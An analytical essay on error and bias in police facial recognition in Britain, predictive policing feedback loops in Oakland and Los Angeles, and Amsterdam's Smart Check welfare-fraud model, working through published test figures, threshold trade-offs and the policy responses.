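Lowering the similarity score required for a match produces more correct matches and more false ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how Cognitec's software performed on photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The reference collection held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people and of men and women. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose pictures were in the collection and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures were not.

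With no threshold at all, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The difficulty is knowing when to return nobody.

| Threshold | Right person missed, per 1,000 searches | Wrong person listed, per 1,000 searches for people not in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

The averages combine groups with very different false match rates. At a threshold of 0.8, every 1,000 searches for people not in the collection are expected to produce 40 false matches for Asian people, 55 for Black people and 0.4 for White people. The rates also differ by sex within these groups.

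| Person in the probe image | Wrong person listed at 0.8, per 1,000 | Right person missed at 0.8, per 1,000 | Right person missed at 0.9, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 30 | 8 | 31 |
| Asian men | 53 | 4 | 10 |
| Black women | 99 | 6 | 99 |
| Black men | 4 | 11 | 170 |
| White women | 1 | 14 | 79 |
| White men | 0 | 12 | 95 |

At a setting of 0.9, the software made no false matches for any group, but it missed 71 more people per 1,000 than at 0.8, and 159 more per 1,000 among Black men. The stricter setting therefore replaces a gap between groups in false matches with a gap in missed identifications, which matters if the person in the picture is a missing child or a dangerous suspect. In this test, 0.85 was a reasonable compromise. Black women still had 12 false matches per 1,000 at that setting, but the laboratory judged that the differences between groups were not statistically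 significant.

These rates are imprecise. The sample included 60 Black women, so their false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The 168 White volunteers account for roughly 1,600 searches, so a rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false match. The groups clearly differ at 0.8, but the often-quoted figure of "almost 100 times" for Black women compared with White women could easily have been 50 or 200.

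That ratio rises with the threshold, even as the difference in the number of false matches shrinks. A false match was about 5 times as likely for a Black woman as for a White woman at 0.7, 12 times as likely at 0.75, and 99 times as likely at 0.8. Over the same settings, the number of extra false matches for Black women compared with White women fell from 567 per 1,000 searches to 353 and then to 98. Someone who looked only at the ratio might therefore wrongly conclude that stricter settings are less fair.

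How likely a listed name is to be right depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database, which the software has no information about. In 1,000 searches for Black women at 0.8, if half of the women are in the database, about 497 searches find the right person and 50 list only wrong people, so 9% of the results are false. If only a tenth are in it, 99 searches find the right person and 89 list only wrong people, so nearly half of the results are false. For White women in the second case, the share is about 1%. Officers who treat all possible matches as equally reliable will be wrong about Black women much more often than about White women.

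### Nineteen million photographs

The laboratory's collection was about a hundredth the size of the national database, and a larger database contains more people who happen to look like the suspect. If every stored photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, the average rate of 2.7% at 0.8 would become

1 − (1 − 0.027)^105.6 ≈ 94%

This figure is too high because false matches concentrate on certain faces instead of spreading evenly, so nobody can apply the laboratory's rates directly to real searches.

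The gap between groups could shrink as the database grows, because most false matches come from the suspect's own group. The test collection held about 30,000 pictures of each group, but the national database presumably has a similar mix of groups to the people police arrest. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, 1% were Black women and 69% were White men. In a database of 19 million pictures, that would be about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. A White man therefore has many more possible lookalikes in a real search than in the test.

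The volunteers' faces were also in focus and large in the frame, whereas some users submit blurred images or images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account of the inspectorate's report. A poor picture of the right person gets a lower score, so a threshold that seems lenient in the laboratory can rule out correct matches in practice.

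The Home Office and police chiefs have refused to say which threshold forces use. However, the Home Office says that at the police threshold, the algorithm would find a person who is in the collection in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, which suggests that forces use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

### Does training data explain the gap?

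The obvious explanation is that the network was trained on too few Black and Asian faces. If few of the training photographs show Black women, learning the details that distinguish one Black woman from another hardly lowers the average error. The vectors for different Black women then end up close together, so strangers get high similarity scores. But vendors don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check what Cognitec used.

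The best indirect evidence comes from NIST's 2019 tests. Most algorithms produced more false positives for East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but several developed in China reversed this pattern and had low false positive rates for East Asians. This shows that East Asian faces are not harder for every algorithm to tell apart. Chinese developers probably had more Chinese faces to train on, but they may also have tuned and tested their systems on local faces. The reversal therefore suggests that where an algorithm is developed affects its errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

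A simple shortage of Black faces in the training data doesn't fit the British results very well. It should affect both sexes, yet at a threshold of 0.8 the software produced about 25 times as many false matches for Black women as for Black men. Black women might have been especially scarce in the data, or hairstyles and make-up might make their photographs harder to match. The software also recognised Asian people best at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.8 it confused them with strangers far more often than it did White people. A network that had learned little about Asian faces might be expected to do badly on both measures.

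Scarce data may not explain every gap in error rates between groups. People aged 21 to 29 had 52 false matches per 1,000, compared with one for those over 41, even though young adults are not rare in photo collections. A quarter of the reference pictures showed people over about 40, whose ages spanned more than three decades, and a similar number showed people in their twenties. A young volunteer therefore had many more people of the same age to be confused with. The differences between ethnic groups need another explanation, because the laboratory had balanced its collection by ethnicity.

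Bad lighting also probably didn't cause the false matches, given the quality of the photographs, though it may have contributed to the missed matches among Black men. A firmer answer would require training the same network on several mixtures of faces and comparing the results. Only Cognitec can do that with its software.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office received the first signs of bias in March 2024, according to *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. Wilding and Boffey describe what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on police documents they obtained. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the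 forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later.

Forces had complained that the search now produced too few leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. One document described "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

How much that fall matters depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. Out of every 1,000 searches, the number producing a possible match fell from 560 to 140, a loss of 420. If the setting changed from 0.8 to 0.9 and real pictures behaved like those in the laboratory, the change would have removed only about 40 of the 560 results, even if all of them had included the right person. So either most of the lost leads were false, or real pictures of the right person score much lower than laboratory ones. The complaint would be a serious reason for going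 back only in the second case. The published percentages can't show which is true, because they count possible matches, not confirmed identifications.

DESIblitz reported that Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the council, said the decision was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. She added that police had reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers review every result before any further action. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, replied that the episode raises the question of whether face recognition "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He also said that wrong matches waste police time.

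The police faced a real trade-off, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But their argument for the lower threshold depends on the human check, which is supposed to stop the extra false matches from becoming arrests.

### When officers check the match

A search makes it harder for an officer to check a match by eye, because the software picks the most similar faces out of millions. Even a false match tends to look like the suspect, so a resemblance is weak evidence that the match is correct.

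In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a hundred miles away. They held him for nearly ten hours. A facial recognition search had matched his custody photograph with security footage of another man of South Asian heritage, who Choudhury said looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police admitted to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied that the arrest was unlawful because investigators had also made their own visual comparison, which would mean that they too mistook Choudhury for the other man.

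South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man they had wrongly arrested after he ranked 32nd on a list of candidates. In the laboratory test, the right person always ranked first or second when the software could process the picture. Poor images can push the right person further down, but ranking 32nd was still very weak grounds for suspicion.

Two cases can't show how often this happens. The police documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from database searches up to November 2025. That is weak reassurance, because people may never learn that their name first came from software. In December 2025, the month before Choudhury's arrest, the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces said that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

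The inspectorate's report of November 2026 is better evidence about routine practice. It found that some investigators did not know that a result was intelligence, not evidence, and some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied on results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. According to CaraComp's summary, police do not always log their use of the software, which makes mistakes hard to trace. The inspectors also found that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. The higher threshold had cut that share to 14% in 2024, so forces were probably still using a lower one, unless the two figures are based on different ways of counting searches.

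### Who bears the errors

The British case most directly supports one of the narrower claims about power, that whoever runs a system chooses which errors other people must bear. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the council, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. Police were using a stricter setting but returned to the lower one, knowing which groups it exposed to more false matches.

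Outsiders had little chance to object. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, but the test results did not come out until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only a week before the results came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

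The evidence gives more qualified support to the claim that errors fall hardest on disadvantaged groups. A false match harms someone in the database, not the unknown person in the probe image. The laboratory therefore used a threshold of 0.7 to estimate who would come top of the list if police searched for people who were not in the database, with each group making up the same share of searches as it does of arrests.

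| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

Every minority group has a larger share of the false matches than of the arrests. The true imbalance is probably smaller, because this estimate also relies on the balanced test collection, which contains too few White doubles. The laboratory says the mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. If police ran equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would make up an estimated 37% of the false top matches instead of 9%.

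Police also choose whose face to scan. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for a match on the spot. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that ethnic minority people made up 24% of those officers selected for these checks in 2025, but about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested. The 24% figure is based on only 271 people, and the disparity comes from officers' decisions before the software runs. The force said that the figures raised concerns and that it was reviewing its approach.

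Choudhury's case also suggests a feedback loop, though it doesn't show how many people are affected. His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture, and his second wrongful arrest added another. Wilding recounts that a judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping such photographs, and in 2026 the inspectors still found images that forces should have deleted. A person arrested once, even by mistake, can then be matched in any later search, much as past policing shapes the records used in predictive policing.

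### The replacement and the planned law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. Its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test says that, at some settings, the algorithm searches accurately with no significant demographic variation. In 2019, NIST named Idemia among the developers whose search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false positives. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) went further and called the new algorithm "without bias". Forces can start to adopt it in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned about the old one's bias.

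"Without bias" is a stronger claim than the one in the test summary. The summary gives no error rates by group, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. At the 0.85 setting, Cognitec's software produced 12 false matches per 1,000 for Black women and none for White women, a difference that was not statistically significant. More importantly, the software also had settings with few or no false matches, and police moved away from a stricter one because it produced too few leads. According to the summary, later changes to the new system's settings are a matter of operational policy for the police.

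An earlier laboratory test of a third system, NEC's NeoFace, also found that results depended on the settings. ID Tech reports that the system produced no false positives at a threshold of 0.64, but at 0.58 and below, Black people again received significantly more of them than Asian and White people. Different vendors' thresholds use different scales, so they can't be compared directly. A better algorithm can reduce the trade-off, but someone still has to choose a threshold.

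The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, has audited several forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) reported good practice and room for improvement at Essex and Leicestershire. Essex had paused its live cameras before the audit because it had identified possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO's wider report in August found mixed compliance, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

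On 4 November 2026, the government announced a law specifically on police face recognition. The Home Office says forces will have to use technology that has passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the watchdog will also absorb the existing oversight roles.

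William Webster, who holds one of those roles as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he noted that it leaves open how national technical and operational standards will emerge, and who will judge whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable. Both questions bear on the choice of threshold, which a chief constable made for every force in 2024. When Webster published his statement on 17 November, the government had not yet laid the bill before Parliament.

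## Choosing whom to investigate for crime and welfare fraud

Police could match Alvi Choudhury's photograph only because officers had wrongly arrested him once before. Software that chooses which streets to patrol, or which benefit applicants to investigate, also learns from records that officials created. An offence enters those records only if somebody notices it and an official writes it down:

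recorded offences = offences × chance that an official records each one

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year, and police record 10% of them in the first district and 2% in the second. The records show 100 offences in the first and 20 in the second, so a model trained on them will treat the first district as having five times as much drug crime. Testing the model on next year's records won't expose the mistake if police keep patrolling as before, because those records will show about 100 and 20 again.

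Residents also affect which crimes get recorded. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that about 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene. It also cites research in Kensington, which found that police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, and that people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Burglary records therefore depend mostly on who calls the police, while drug records depend much more on where police look, since drug use rarely has a victim to report it.

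### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known study of this problem is *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They needed a measure of drug use that didn't come from the police, so they built a synthetic population with the same demographic make-up as Oakland, California, and used a national health survey from 2011 to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a city grid.

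The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but in 2010 police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard as in areas outside them. Residents of these two areas were mostly non-white and low-income.

Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm borrows its mathematics from the study of earthquakes and treats each crime as a shock that makes others nearby more likely for a while. For one square of the grid,

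predicted rate = μ + θω × ( e^(−ωt₁) + e^(−ωt₂) + … )

where μ is the square's background rate, t₁, t₂ and so on are the days since each recorded crime there, θ is the number of further crimes that one crime sets off on average, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, a crime recorded yesterday adds 0.027 to today's expected number of crimes, and one recorded a month ago adds 0.0015. The formula contains nothing about race or income.

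They ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it marked each square for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. According to the American Mathematical Society, estimated drug use was similar in all three groups and slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%.

That disparity came entirely from the original records, because extra patrols had no effect on the data in this run. In another run, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The predicted difference between the targeted squares and the rest then kept growing. Because they assumed the 20% figure, this run shows that a feedback loop is possible but not how strong one would be in practice.

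In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol responded that it did not predict drug crimes, because they "can be selectively enforced" in different neighbourhoods. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study did not use any predictions the company had made for police.

Lum responded to such objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where she worked. She and Isaac had chosen drugs because they could compare the police data with a health survey, and she argued that uneven policing or reporting will bias records of any crime. Critics had also objected that the estimates placed drug use at people's homes, when people don't always take drugs there. She replied that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors.

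Her general point is sound, but the size of the bias, and whom it favours, can vary by crime. If residents of a poor district rarely report burglaries, a model trained on burglary reports will send too few patrols there. Akpinar and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation based on reporting rates in Bogotá. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes two different models that both predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the actual crime rate.

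### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced the feedback loop to a model simple enough to solve. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Each day, the police draw a ball, send their one officer to that district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The more records a district has, the more often the officer goes there.

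In an invented example, two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but North starts with 30 crime records and South with 10. The police make 400 patrols per round, split in proportion to the records, and on average one patrol in five finds a crime in either district. In the first round, North gets 300 patrols and 60 new records, and South gets 100 patrols and 20 new records. The totals are now 90 and 30, so North still has 75% of the records and will get 75% of the next patrols.

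Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that officers find, and a larger share of them in the district that officers visit more. Police keep each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the first round, they keep 25% of North's 60 new records and 75% of South's 20, which is 15 from each.

| | Records without correction (North, South) | North's share | Records with correction (North, South) | North's share |
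|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 10 | 75% | 30, 10 | 75% |
| After round 1 | 90, 30 | 75% | 45, 25 | 64% |
| After round 2 | 150, 50 | 75% | 63, 43 | 59% |
| After round 3 | 210, 70 | 75% | 83, 63 | 57% |

With the correction, North's share falls towards 50%. Without it, the police never learn that the districts are alike, however much data they collect.

Individual runs differ from the average because an area that gains extra records early by chance then gets more patrols, which add more records. If North starts with 30 records and South with 10, North's long-run share of patrols will usually be between about 60% and 87%. If they start with only 3 and 1, North has a 27% chance of ending up with more than 90% of patrols, and South has a one in eight chance of getting the majority.

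Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. In an often-quoted example with rates of 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues proved that police who don't correct for the feedback will eventually send every patrol to the district with 11%. The proof doesn't cover how long this takes. Starting from equal records, the higher-crime district's share of patrols would on average reach 90% only after the other district's records had grown about 3.5-billion-fold (9¹⁰). Runaway feedback matters in practice when crime rates differ more or when the algorithm drops old records, as PredPol's does.

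Both conditions held when the team applied the urn model to Oakland, using Lum and Isaac's data and giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Of the two districts with the most recorded drug incidents, the first had 609 records and the second had 379. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there.

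Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the police are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the team's formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run, not far above the correct 56.7%. If discovered crimes have a weight of 7%, roughly their share when victims and witnesses report 80% of crimes and police discover 6%, the district gets 56.9%. The loop could therefore be almost harmless for burglary, even though it is strong for drug arrests.

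That calculation assumes residents report the same share of crimes everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this. Their correction accounts for how often officers visit a district, but not for officers who make an arrest in one place for something they would ignore in another. When Ensign and colleagues used the correction to filter the data going into PredPol's algorithm, its predictions stayed around the correct ratio but still fluctuated a lot.

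### A field trial in Los Angeles

The main evidence from real policing comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, and the officers weren't told which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

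*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The figures below are the shares of arrests that were of Black, Latino and white people.

| Division | Black share, analyst days | Black share, algorithm days | Latino share, analyst days | Latino share, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
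| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 29.7% | 30.0% |

The differences are tiny and not statistically significant. But few of these arrests happened inside the boxes, so the totals would hardly change even if the algorithm had a large effect there. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 169 to 326 across the three divisions. Arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182, of Latino people from 67 to 112, and of white people from 20 to 32. A test comparing days within each division found no significant change in the racial make-up of these arrests either, but there were so few arrests that it could have missed a moderate change.

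The algorithm's boxes also had about twice as many reported crimes as the analysts'. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm sent officers to places with more crime but did not make officers more inclined to arrest people.

The trial compared an algorithm with analysts who might have had the same bias, so it doesn't settle whether predictive policing is fair. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. Semsar and colleagues object that the trial didn't measure where patrols concentrate after long use. That would have been hard to measure, because police used the algorithm on some days and the analysts on others, and the crimes recorded on both kinds of day went into the same database. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders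 ran the study, so they had an interest in the result. But they limit their conclusion to property crimes that people report, and say that pessimism may be warranted if police use such software for drug crimes or train it on arrests.

Simulations have weaknesses too, because their results depend on what the researchers assume about crime and police. Chapman and colleagues scattered crimes at random over a map and sent simulated police to the ten regions that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest. Clear hotspots formed within 48 days, but only with feedback. Chapman's team blamed the model, but Semsar and colleagues point out that with police in only ten regions, some regions would stand out even if the model had ranked them all equally.

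Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with an older method that sends patrols to areas with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it could later become the less fair method. When they trained the models on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's algorithm and the older method both sent more officers on average to white neighbourhoods. The bias found in Oakland may therefore run in a different direction in another city or with another set of crimes.

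### Training on past investigations in Amsterdam

Welfare offices' records have the same problem, because the offices find errors mostly in the files they check. In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every application for benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases.

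Amsterdam began designing an algorithm called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening of welfare applications. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications and treat groups more equally. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' files, so the reporters wrote tests and city officials ran them on the real data, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains.

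Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postal codes. It also chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where staff decided whether to investigate.

The training data were 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that officials had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that the label was also open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect one group, the model could learn their suspicion as if it were a fact about that group.

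To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of the original model for Dutch citizens and others.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
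|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of those with sound applications | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch citizens by the second measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The figures imply that the city had labeled about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating, though those labels could themselves be biased.

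When these rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't be equal on all four measures. Suppose it flags 450 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and a third of each group's flags, or 150, are wrong. If one group has 400 sound applications and the other has 500, people with sound applications have a 37.5% risk of being flagged in the first group and a 30% risk in the second. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once, so the arithmetic doesn't support Lighthouse's claim that reducing one gap will always widen another.

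Amsterdam chose the third measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were labeled "investigation worthy". If each of the 40 gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 gets 0.83, both groups count as about 50 cases. Similar weights balance the applications without that label. A feature that only reveals nationality then no longer helps lower the model's average loss.

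On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the reweighting covered only nationality. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag parents caring for children full-time than other applicants, and that gap grew.

In 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mainly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

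The city gives a different account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse based its account on tests the city ran for it, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, so both accounts of the model's performance are open to doubt.

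The two accounts of bias may be compatible. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, women would have been 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but the difference would be only about 18 people and could easily be due to chance. (Only the 22% is real; the other numbers are invented.) A pilot of this size could give reason to suspect bias, but it could not confirm it or rule it out.

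Problem applications were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants, and this label shift caused part of the trouble. A model that catches 60% of problem applications and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones would make 300 correct flags and 150 wrong ones if half of 1,000 applications had problems. If only 7% did, it would make 42 correct flags and 279 wrong ones. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would have prevented the excess flags.

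It would not have explained why the errors moved to other groups, and the label shift doesn't explain that either. For each group,

share wrongly flagged = share with sound applications × share of those that the model flags

In the earlier figures, about 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applications were sound. A model that wrongly flagged 14% of all applications in each group would have flagged 35% of the sound non-Dutch applications and about 26% of the sound Dutch ones. At those same rates, if 90% of applications in both groups were sound, the model would wrongly flag about 32% of non-Dutch applicants and 24% of Dutch ones. More sound applications would therefore have hurt non-Dutch applicants most, but the opposite happened.

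Something else must also have contributed. The new applicants may have differed from earlier ones in their assets or housing, the staff who judged the flags may have applied different standards, or the reversal may have been due to chance. Nobody has established which. The reweighting had equalised errors only for the people in the earlier data, just as the X-ray models that were fair in one hospital did not stay fair in another.

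The team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. By its own estimate, the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still lists the advantages claimed before the pilot, including that it judges applications better than staff do.

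### Are caseworkers any fairer?

People involved in the project drew opposite conclusions from it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had argued before the pilot that the model should not be used on real people at all. He wrote that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, and that correcting for this could leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postal codes. Such biases are hard to detect because there are fewer cases from each smaller group. He also doubts that judging people by a prediction from others' past behaviour is legitimate.

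A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that checking everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That is a strong argument against the scale of the checks, but the 3% excludes honest mistakes, which are also worth investigating, and caseworkers screen every application too.

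Few governments measure their caseworkers' errors by group, but Amsterdam did so before the pilot and found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Those who regret the decision cite this result. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the reporters that stopping it was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the recipients' council, agreed that the old process discriminated but did not think this justified the new one.

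The caseworker test shows that removing the software does not remove the bias, but not that caseworkers are as unfair as the model, because the pilot replaced their screening and the two couldn't be compared. Assigning new applications at random to the model or to a caseworker would have allowed a fair comparison. Investigating a small random sample regardless of score would also have revealed problems that the model and the caseworkers had both missed, and provided data for the next model that didn't depend on anyone's suspicions. Neither step would address de Zwart's objection to predicting people's behaviour, which doesn't depend on error rates. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

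### Other European systems

Amsterdam's caution came from earlier Dutch failures. Over six years, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. An official audit, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), examined nine algorithms used across the Dutch government and found that six failed its standards. The nine algorithms served various purposes, so the result isn't a failure rate for fraud detection.

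Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* found statistical support for indirect discrimination in the agency's checks on whether students were entitled to their grants. Journalists had claimed in 2023 that more than 95% of students who appealed against the agency's decisions had a migration background. Algorithm Audit accepts profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions, and without characteristics such as gender.

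Other agencies have done less testing than Amsterdam. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners have taken the agency to court. In Denmark, a company that develops fraud-control algorithms for the benefits system did not tell researchers whether it had checked their effect on human rights, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

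Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. It gave up the model after Lighthouse Reports found bias against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have identified such biases in advance by examining the categories in the model and their history in Dutch welfare policy. That would probably have helped in Rotterdam, where the model used judgments about claimants' clothing and fluency in Dutch. Amsterdam did examine its categories and removed the most suspect ones, but the errors in its pilot still affected some groups more than others.
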